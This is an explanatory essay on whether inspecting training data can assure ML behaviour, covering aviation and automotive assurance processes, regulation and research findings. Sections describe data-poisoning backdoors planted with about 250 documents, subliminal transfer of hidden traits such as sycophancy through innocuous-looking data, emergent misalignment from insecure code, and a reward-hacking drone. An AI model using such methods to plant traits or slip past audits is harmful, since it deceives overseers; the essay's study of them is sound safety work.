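Hawkins and colleagues want developers to know nothing about the verification images, so that their fixes have to work for the whole class of failures. If developers learn that the detector missed a cyclist in a yellow raincoat, they can add that image to the training data and soon have a model that gets it right. The new model may still miss other cyclists in bright raincoats on the road, even though the test no longer reveals the failure.

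The verification team also needs a different attitude, because its job is to find realistic ways to break the model. A development set that represents normal driving is unlikely to contain a car using high beam in fog and rain on an icy road, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. This combination is within the conditions the car might meet, so the verification team should look for it.

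Engineers make many small decisions when preparing all three datasets, such as how to crop images, remove noise and fill in missing values. In a medical example, they estimate a patient's missing blood pressure from the patient's age. These decisions change what the data specifies, and AMLAS requires engineers to log the reason for each one.

The last step of the data stage joins the evidence into an argument, in a standard pattern. The top claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient. Two claims support it:

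- The data requirements are sufficient to make it possible to develop a model that meets the safety requirements. The justification report is the evidence for this.
- The data meets those requirements. This divides into relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and the results of checking the data are the evidence for each.

The second claim can mostly be checked by measuring and counting, for example by searching for empty combinations or re-examining a sample of labels. The first depends on expert judgement that the list of requirements omits nothing important, and a mistake there affects everything below it. If the list omits wheelchairs, for example, a dataset can meet every requirement without including any. The words "make it possible" are deliberate, because Hawkins and colleagues say that data alone cannot guarantee a safe model.

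### The W-shaped process

Aviation has a similar method that puts more emphasis on what happens after training. Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to detailed design and code, and the right side runs up through tests of the code, then the parts, then the whole system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, added a second V for learning, making a W.

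Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps. Ordinary requirements work comes before them and ordinary system testing comes after:

1. Data management: engineers create datasets for training, validation and testing that match the requirements, and label and process them.
2. Learning process management: they choose the candidate architectures, the measures of performance, the way they will select a model and the computers they will train it on.
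3. Model training: they train models, compare them on the validation data and keep the best one.
4. Learning process verification: they evaluate that model on the test data to estimate how well it generalises and to find where it fails.
5. Model implementation: they convert the model to run on the aircraft's own computer.
6. Inference model verification and integration: they check that the converted model is still accurate, and that it is fast enough and fits in memory.
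7. Independent data and learning verification: they go back to the data and check that it met the requirements and that everyone used it correctly.

Checking the data a second time is useful because a good dataset can lose its value as people work with it. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the estimate of how well they generalise. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 95%, and each is scored on 1,000 test images. Some will score higher than others by luck. If their errors were unrelated, the best would score about 96.7% on average, and a team that reported this figure would overstate the model's accuracy by nearly two points. Inspecting the images wouldn't reveal the problem, so an assessor would have to know who used them and when.

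EASA's term for this work is learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) quotes EASA's definition, which covers planned actions to show that engineers have found and corrected errors "in a data-driven learning process". So even the regulator that takes the role of data most seriously defines what must be assured as the process and its result, and five of the seven steps are mainly about something other than data.

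### Nobody has a good measure of completeness

The W-shaped process requires complete and representative data but does not specify how to measure either quality. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, partly to find out how. The *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) reviewed more than 80 publications and tools and identified over fifteen factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative. The MLEAP consortium tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks.

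The results were useful but modest. The consortium had hoped to measure the factors one at a time, but no method it tested could isolate even a few of them. It says that all the methods give "fuzzy" information and that experts still have to interpret the results. Some methods that gave results for tables of numbers or for images did not carry over to other types of data, and experiments on speech recordings produced nothing helpful.

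One of the three tasks was an exception. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones whose correct behaviour is already set out in large lookup tables, and the neural network only has to reproduce them. The data here is a specification, since the tables list the right answer for each combination of inputs, and engineers can check whether the training data leaves any entry out. No such table exists for photographs of streets. ACAS Xu is close to the kind of system that Goodloe recommended working on.

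The consortium advises engineers to use the operational design domain, the written description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work, to decide what data to collect. It also advises them to use the trained model's mistakes as an indication of what the data lacks. This second piece of advice is awkward for anyone who wants to assure the data first, because engineers learn whether the data was good enough partly by training on it.

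People who build these systems report the same difficulty. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten practitioners, most of whom worked on cars or telecommunications, in roles ranging from model developer to functional safety manager. Four described a lack of guidelines for selecting data, a process that often followed unwritten habits. Six said they lacked requirements for how varied the data should be or criteria for when it was complete.

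The interviewees gave examples similar to the pedestrian detector. One had a requirement that images contain a road, but nothing specified what properties the road should have. Another had agreed to collect data "under varying weather conditions", and asked, "What does that mean?" A third wanted to know what proportion of the data should be collected in darkness, rain or snow. AMLAS instructs engineers to record that proportion, but it can't give them the right value.

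Some practitioners also described an unclear design domain. Heyn and colleagues list as a challenge that the domain can depend on the available data, which reverses the order AMLAS recommends. If a team has no pictures of snow, it may decide that the car won't drive in snow. That can be safe, provided that something in the car recognises snow and stops the system from operating.

Five of the ten interviewees said that the safety standards they used gave no suitable guidance for developing machine-learning models. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics in cars, sets targets for how often hardware may fail at random, but for software it relies on developers following the right process. One interviewee said that the standard didn't cover whether data is representative. The interviews show that experienced teams at large companies were training safety-related models without an agreed way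 to specify the data, though a sample of ten people chosen for their variety can't show how common these problems are across the industry.

### What the rules require so far

The car industry has since gained ISO/PAS 8800, a document on safety and AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, has a lower status than a full ISO standard.

Aviation does not yet have an equivalent. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE International are jointly preparing a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It will cover dataset quality and management, training, verification and implementation, following a W-shaped path like EASA's. EUROCAE's page for *WG-114*, the working group responsible, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

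That date has moved before, as EUROCAE once aimed to publish by the end of 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the American regulator, gave June 2026 as the target and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The first issue will apply only to models that learn from labelled data before deployment and don't change afterwards. It will also exclude A and B, aviation's two highest assurance levels, which are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or nearly so.

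The regulators disagree about how much such a standard can establish. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft concentrates on how engineers develop a model rather than on how they evaluate the model that flies. The FAA wants evidence that the data covers all valid inputs, but it also wants evidence of other things, including the model's expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. EASA worries more about whether the standard will be ready in time to support its own rules.

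EASA published a first proposal for those rules in November 2025. In Halldale's interview *Navigating the Runway*, the agency said that organisations would have to define an operational domain for each system, ensure that their data accurately represents it, trace where the data came from, keep their datasets independent of each other and control the quality of labels. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan's (2026) *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) states that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it", and suggests that, for now, authorities ask applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets, and whether the data is representative.

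The broadest legal requirement is Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the data used to develop high-risk AI systems. Standard Intelligence's *data governance*, a compliance guide, lists the article's criteria as relevance, representativeness, freedom from errors and completeness. These are close to the four properties in AMLAS. The Act's own wording is less strict, since it requires data that is sufficiently representative, and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the system's purpose. It doesn't specify how many night-time images are enough either, so a company will still have to justify its own number.

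Article 10 does not yet bind anyone. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into many regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The amendment also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This makes it easier to check some data for balance. For example, finding out whether a system works equally well for disabled people may require information about who is disabled.

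Article 10 won't apply directly to the pedestrian detector even after those dates. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, but requires the EU to take the Act's standards for high-risk systems into account when writing new rules under those laws. In aviation, EASA presents its 2025 proposal as its response to that part of the Act.

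## Does examining the data reveal what the model will do?

An inspector can find out where a dataset came from, how people labelled it and which conditions it covers. It is much harder to predict from those facts how a model will behave, even where the data causes the behaviour.

### Deleting race but keeping the postcode

Bloomfield and Rushby consider a system for which racial bias is a recognised hazard. Deleting race from the records, both in training and in use, is an obvious precaution that may fail because the model could rely on a proxy, meaning another attribute that carries much of the same information, such as a postcode.

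Suppose a bank's staff approved loans for 80% of applicants from racial group A and 40% of equally creditworthy applicants from racial group B. Group A makes up 90% of applicants in one postcode and 10% in another of the same size. The staff therefore approved 76% of applicants in the first postcode and 44% in the second. A model that is given only postcodes and reproduces those rates will approve about 73% of group A and 47% of group B. Deleting race from the data narrows the gap from 40 percentage points to about 26 but does not remove it.

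Bloomfield and Rushby think it is better to keep the race field and fill it in at random during training. This should teach the model to ignore the field, but unless someone also deals with the postcodes, the gap in this example stays at 26 points. They also suggest running the finished system on the same case several times, changing only the race, and comparing its decisions. That would catch a system that uses the race field directly, but not one that relies on postcodes. They call the assurance from such methods weak and would combine it with statistically valid testing.

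An inspector who knows each applicant's race can measure how well postcodes predict it. Inspection can therefore find a proxy if the inspector thinks to check for that attribute and has records of it. A proxy is harder to find when it is a combination of ten fields, none of which predicts the attribute well alone.

### Patterns that people can't see

An inspector can read every field in a loan record, but images can contain predictive patterns that people don't notice, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). An adversarial example is an input with a tiny change, often invisible to a person, that makes a model give the wrong answer. The researchers altered a photograph of a dog, for example, until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this throughout a training set, so most of the labels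 looked wrong to a person.

A new network trained only on these images recognised objects in unaltered photographs far better than chance. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that correlate with cats in unaltered photographs too. Ilyas and colleagues called such patterns non-robust features, because slightly altering an image can reverse them.

An inspector would have rejected that dataset as mislabelled and expected any model trained on it to be useless. For a pedestrian detector, it is more worrying if an inspector approves a dataset because its labels are correct. Correctly labelled street images can contain non-robust features too, and looking at them won't show whether the detector will rely on a person's outline or on some faint texture.

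### A love of cats, passed on in numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in language models, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
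3. They fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists, which means training an existing model a little further. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often picks up the teacher's preference, although a person reading the lists would find only numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Cloud and colleagues' number experiments, this happened only when the teacher and student started from the same base model or from models that already behaved alike.

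A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Say the student has parameters θ, and the teacher is a copy whose parameters have moved by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own movement is

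Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, whatever the input was about. The argument doesn't apply if the two models start from unrelated parameters. Madl (2026) points out in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that this kind of result establishes that a trait can transfer, but not how strongly.

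Madl also works with a miniature version that Cloud and colleagues devised. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits. It also has extra outputs that play no part in its training objective. A student with the same random starting parameters then learns to copy only those extra outputs, on images of pure noise. The student recognises digits well above chance, even though it never trains on one.

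The training settings matter as well. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. The rank limits how complicated the correction can be. With a teacher that loved wolves, they measured how often the student's answers mentioned wolves, which the original model did 8.9% of the time:

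| LoRA rank | Answers that mention wolves |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

When Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. It also nearly disappeared at rank 32 when they asked about animals without the standard opening instruction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA. That makes it less alarming as a way for traits to spread, but it also makes behaviour harder to predict from data, because a setting that someone inspecting the data would never see can determine whether the trait appears.

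Fragile traits can still persist through several generations of models. Vo and colleagues trained chains of ten models, each a fresh copy of the same base model fine-tuned on its predecessor's number lists. The original teacher mentioned owls in every test answer, the first student in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. These rates come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced plenty of usable lists. Without the standard opening instruction, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction, which a test of behaviour alone would have missed.

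Knowing the teacher's preference isn't enough to predict what the student will prefer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) tracked 30 possible answers at a time, such as 30 colours. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of cases, the probability of some other answer rose more than that of the teacher's preferred answer. By chance the figure would be about 97%, so the teacher's preference does influence the student's, but only loosely.

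Training data can sometimes pass on a hidden trait even when the models don't share a starting point. Aden-Ali and colleagues took existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers and kept those where a secret instruction, such as to be extremely sycophantic, most strengthened a model's preference for the preferred answer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that training on the selected pairs increases the chosen trait, and reports that the effect carries over to different student models. Because the method selects pairs without editing them, an inspector could approve every pair and still miss the bias in the selection.

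That paper also offers the best evidence that examining the data can work, if a model does it. Its method searches for an instruction that would account for the data, and it found instructions that reflected the hidden trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the parameters instead. Egan and colleagues fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher, then search for a parameter change that is nearly the same in every copy, because the teacher's trait should stay constant while changes that reflect a particular skill vary with the task. When they amplified the shared change, the model brought up the hidden animal in unrelated conversations.

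This method can find a trait that nobody suspected, but only after training. Madl looked for checks that would work before training. In the digit experiment, comparing the student's first training step with the teacher's movement predicted transfer with a rank correlation of about 0.95. No such check was reliable for the traits Madl tested in real language models. A tendency to agree with false statements passed to students at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.

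### Insecure code and bad characters

Unlike in subliminal learning, a reader can easily see the fault in the data that causes "emergent misalignment", but would not expect its effect. Betley and colleagues, who reported the phenomenon in 2025, fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) puts the rate of misaligned answers at 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

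Betley and colleagues then repeated the training with the same flawed code, but with requests that said it was for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, although a vulnerability scanner would give both datasets the same result. When Nadaf tested a smaller model with 14 billion parameters, the educational version produced at least as many bad answers as the original, so the effect of context may depend on the model.

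The leading explanation involves what the model learned before fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) suggest that pretraining teaches a model many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give such answers, along with that character's other habits. They broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into many features. One of these was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. Artificially strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

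Nadaf's experiments support this. Nadaf identified a small set of internal directions that represented reckless versus careful speakers before any fine-tuning on bad advice. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data.

A defender of the slogan could point out that the characters may also have come from data, namely the pretraining text. If so, the inspector has to do more than read 6,000 examples. The inspector also has to predict which characters a model will form from a large part of the web, and which of them the examples will strengthen. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried a much easier version of this prediction. Using the model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning, they could account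 for 20% to 50% of the variation in how badly the model later answered them.

The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment also varies. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and changed the proportion of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% was insecure. The internal feature rose with only 5% bad examples, when misalignment on the behavioural tests was still zero. A limit of 5% bad examples might therefore look safe on those tests even though the model had already begun to change.

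### A few documents among hundreds of millions

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants harmful examples in the training data. One aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. People used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, so attacks would become impractical as datasets grew.

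In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They used a relatively harmless backdoor that made a model produce gibberish.

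For the largest models, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If ordinary documents average 1,000 tokens, that is 250 documents among about 260 million. An inspector reading at random would have to read about three million of them for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would then have to recognise it. Checking 300 random examples can show that an error rate is probably below 1%, but that could still leave up to 2.6 million faulty documents. Ordinary tests of the model wouldn't help much either, because a backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger.

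The result doesn't show that the same number would work for much larger models or for subtler behaviour. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Automated filters may also catch crude poison that a random sample would miss. But an assurance argument needs a justification other than harmful examples being a tiny share of the data.

### Removing knowledge by removing text

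Controlling the data works much better for keeping a model ignorant of something. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological topics that could help someone cause harm, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A quick search flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter deleted all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining text. In the later part of training, a milder filter passed them to a small classifier and restored those the classifier judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

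The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed topics, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

This is good evidence that people can deliberately determine a model's abilities by choosing its data. It is probably easier to keep a model ignorant of a subject than to make it behave well. Detailed technical facts have to come from somewhere, and a filter can look for the words people use to state them. A disposition such as malice or flattery has no such vocabulary, and the numbers in the cat experiment would pass any list of forbidden words.

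The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. So the filter controls what information the model gets from training, but not what a system containing the model can do. O'Brien and colleagues had to test the trained models to learn that the filter had worked, because searching the remaining text and finding nothing dangerous would not have been enough.

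### Tracing an output back to its examples

Data attribution starts from the other end. Given something that a model has done, it tries to find the training examples responsible. The most direct way is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of examples. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

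parameters without example i ≈ θ + (1/n) H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here θ stands for the trained parameters and n for the number of examples. The gradient gᵢ measures how example i's loss changes with the parameters, and H measures how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. Multiplying the estimated parameter change by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the estimated change in that loss.

The estimate is easy to check by hand for a model with one parameter. Suppose the model predicts a car's stopping distance by averaging ten measurements. The average is 30 metres, and one measurement is 50 metres. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the gradient for that measurement is 30 − 50 = −20. The formula gives an estimated average of 30 − 20/10 = 28 metres if that measurement is removed. The exact average would be 250/9, or about 27.8 metres.

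The formula is much less reliable for large neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum and that removing an example moves the parameters only slightly. The number of entries in H is the square of the number of parameters, so researchers have to approximate H. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Checking the estimates by retraining is also unreliable, because a new random seed can change a model's answer more than removing one example does.

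Examples also overlap. If a dataset contains 500 nearly identical frames of one person crossing a road, removing any one frame will hardly matter, because the model can learn the same thing from the others. Each frame therefore has little influence, although together they may explain why the detector works on that street. For these reasons, influence estimates seem more useful for listing suspicious examples than for proving what caused a failure. An engineer can then remove all the listed examples and retrain.

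Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, show why that last experiment is worth doing. They used a different kind of attribution, ranking a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features behind emergent misalignment. As one might expect, the top documents included stories of villains and domination. But fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, while fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did.

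The documents were clearly related to the features, but that doesn't show that they caused the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues suspect that the cause is the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of machine-written text. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest it is the format, because human-written answers from a chemistry forum also produced broad misalignment. But even the most popular answers had this effect, so some of it may come from further training weakening earlier safety training.

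Attribution also needs a trained model and an output to explain, so it can't be used to predict behaviour before training. Even afterwards, it may not give a useful explanation. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that even if someone correctly traced a strange behaviour to a set of number lists, the connection would still be unclear.

### What an inspector can establish

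For a pedestrian detector, these findings divide the work roughly as follows:

| Subject | What inspecting the data can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance | Which cameras, people and models produced the images and labels | Whether a source has passed on a habit that nobody has noticed |
| Coverage | How many images show wheelchair users at night | Which features of those images the detector will use |
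| Known faults | Whether a search finds missing boxes, duplicates or forbidden material | Whether there are faults that nobody has described, and what they would do |

Provenance deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it can help when the content of the data reveals nothing. No one can see a love of cats in a list of numbers, but a record can show which model wrote the list and whether the student model shares its starting point. Controlling who can add documents to a dataset is more practical than searching hundreds of millions of documents for 250 bad ones. Carmakers could face a similar problem if they use an old detector to label images for a new one. The labels may look correct in every sample that an expert checks, but with a record of where they came from, engineers would at least know which old detector's weaknesses to test for in the new one.

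## What plays the part of data in reinforcement learning?

All of these checks assume there is a dataset to inspect before training starts. In reinforcement learning there usually isn't one, because the policy produces its own training data by acting, and training keeps changing how it acts.

For a pedestrian detector, engineers supply the data and the algorithm separately, so the slogan can compare them. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm helps to produce the data, so the comparison no longer works. Anyone who wants to keep the slogan has to say that the intelligence is in the sources of the agent's experience, such as the simulator and the reward function.

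### A formula with the policy inside it

Consider a drone that learns in a simulator to land on a pad. At each step t it is in some situation sₜ (its position, its speed, the wind), takes an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ. Most methods look for the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 today. E stands for the average over all the flights that might happen, weighted by their probability:

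P(flight) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Supervised learning averages the loss over n examples that don't depend on the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, the probability of each flight depends on the policy π, so changing the policy also changes the flights it learns from.

| Part of the formulas | In the drone example | Where it comes from |
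| --- | --- | --- |
| p(s₀) | where flights start, and in what wind | developer |
| P(s₁ given s₀, a₀) | how the simulated drone responds to its motors | developer |
| r | points for staying near the pad and for landing | developer |
| γ | how much later points count | developer |
| π | the flying itself | training |

Suppose an early policy has a 20% chance at each step of drifting away from the pad for good, and a later policy has a 1% chance. After ten steps, the early policy is still near the pad in 11% of its flights and the later one in 90%. The simulator and the code are the same, but the two policies produce very different data.

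A developer can record every step, but the record exists only after training, and most of it comes from policies that training has since replaced. Some teams instead train on a fixed record of earlier experience, a method called offline reinforcement learning. They have a dataset to inspect, but the new policy may still encounter situations that the record doesn't contain.

The developer normally supplies a source of data, which consists of the environment, the starting conditions, the reward function and an exploration method. Exploration means trying actions that don't currently look best. If no flight ever touches the pad, the points for landing have no effect on training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes this point about language models, where exploration determines which kinds of behaviour the reward function evaluates.

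Random exploration often isn't enough to learn tasks with rare rewards. In *Applying Policy Gradient Methods to Open-Ended Domains*, Sullivan investigates why policy gradient methods, which make well-rewarded actions more likely, fail on such tasks when used alone. Sullivan's dissertation proposes a curriculum that divides a task into parts the policy can learn. The order of the tasks then also shapes the data.

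### Go without human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the hardest case for the slogan. It learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules, without a single human game, and beat the strongest programs of its time. Its network started with random parameters and improved by repeating a cycle:

1. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
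2. A search uses those outputs to look ahead through possible continuations, which usually gives better move probabilities than the network's own.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself, choosing its moves by search.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the winner of the game.

In this cycle the algorithm generates the labels. DeepMind had already compared this approach with learning from people when it tested AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. The self-taught program played much better Go than a network trained on human experts' games, although that network was better at predicting human moves.

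AlphaZero used one algorithm to learn Go, chess and shogi, and the resulting players differ because the rules differ. This supports the claim that the environment determines behaviour. The rules of Go do determine good play, but finding it takes a lot of computation, just as finding the prime factors of a large number does. Earlier programs had the same rules and played far worse. An inspector could read the rules, which fit on a page, and still not know how AlphaZero will answer a particular opening.

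Go also suits this method unusually well. The simulator is perfect because the rules fully define the game, and winning is exactly what people want the program to do. A driving simulator only approximates real roads, and nobody has a scoring rule for driving as clear as winning is for Go.

Even in Go, self-play leaves gaps in what a program learns. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes an attack on KataGo, an open-source program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. The researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games, although human amateurs could beat it easily. KataGo had presumably seen few positions like those the opponent created, because it had learned mostly from its own games and strong players don't play that way.

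### A drone that never lands

Suppose the drone earns 1 point for each step near its pad and 10 points for landing, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, hovering forever is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Hovering for k steps and then landing is worth 100 − 90 × 0.99ᵏ:

| Steps of hovering before landing | Discounted reward |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 18.6 |
| 100 | 67.1 |
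| 500 | 99.4 |
| never lands | 100.0 |

Each extra step of hovering adds to the total reward, so the best policy never lands, and an algorithm that learns not to land is working correctly. The fault is in the reward, because whoever designed it presumably meant the points for being near the pad to encourage the descent and overlooked that landing would end those points.

The checks that work for a labelled dataset wouldn't find this fault, because every recorded reward matches the reward function exactly and so there are no wrong labels. To find it, an inspector would have to do the sum above or watch the drone fly. The sum is easy here because there are only two rewards and one decision.

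Raising the landing bonus above 100 would fix the problem. So would lowering γ below 0.9, because hovering forever would then be worth less than 10. The second fix makes the task harder to separate from the algorithm, because engineers often tune γ as if it were a training setting.

What the drone learns also depends on the order in which it learns. A beginner with a 20% chance of drifting away at each step can expect only about 4.8 points from hovering, so landing looks better. Hovering scores more than landing only once the chance of drifting falls below about 9%. If the drone discovers landing early in a run, it might settle on landing every time and never practise hovering long enough to find out that it can score more. In another run with a different random seed, it might get good at hovering first.

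Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to explore first. In this example, the run that produces the drone people wanted is the one that fails to find the highest-reward policy. A better exploration method could find that policy and produce a drone that never lands.

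### When details of the code matter

Because early behaviour affects later data, small differences in the algorithm can grow. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. When they split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the averages looked like results from two different algorithms. Different programmers' versions of the same published algorithm also performed quite differently.

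PPO (proximal policy optimisation) had largely replaced the older method TRPO, and its inventors had presented a new way of limiting each change to the policy as the main advance. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom et al., 2020) found that most of PPO's advantage came instead from details of its code, such as how it scaled rewards and reduced the learning rate over time. An assessor who checked only the published mathematics would have missed the main reason PPO worked better.

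*Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning more directly, using small networks of the same type trained on a decision task, some with PPO and some on correct answers. Drawing the starting parameters from a wider range made oscillating internal activity much more common in the PPO networks and had a negligible effect on the supervised ones. This result concerns the networks' internal activity on one simple task, and doesn't show that the PPO networks made more mistakes.

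Some later algorithms are much less sensitive to their settings. DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains inside it, used the same settings on more than 150 tasks. But researchers still can't assume that a comparison between algorithms in one environment will hold in another. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) tested four algorithms on two versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that conclusions from one version did not hold for the other.

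Reinforcement learning on language models seems less sensitive to the choice of algorithm. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared six popular algorithms and found only small differences between them. One likely reason is that a pretrained language model can already do much of the task before reinforcement learning begins, so early exploration depends less on luck.

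### Random rewards that raised test scores

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to make language models better at mathematics and programming. The model writes an answer, and an automatic checker gives 1 point if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. The questions form a fixed dataset, but the model learns from its own answers.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker's rewards with random ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 percentage points in accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes in its review of the debate that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

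Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model's gains must have come from somewhere else. *Spurious Rewards* points to the training algorithm, GRPO, a variant of PPO. GRPO makes the steps in better-than-average answers more likely and those in worse-than-average answers less likely. With random rewards, these changes should roughly cancel out. But GRPO also uses clipping, which stops it from pushing a step's probability further once an update has changed it by more than a set fraction.

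If the fraction is 20%, the limits for a step that the model takes 90% of the time are 72% and 108%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so clipping sometimes blocks a push downwards but never upwards. For a step that the model takes 1% of the time, clipping blocks upward pushes beyond 1.2%. On average, clipping therefore makes the model's common habits more common. One of Qwen's habits was to work through problems in the style of computer code, which apparently suited the test.

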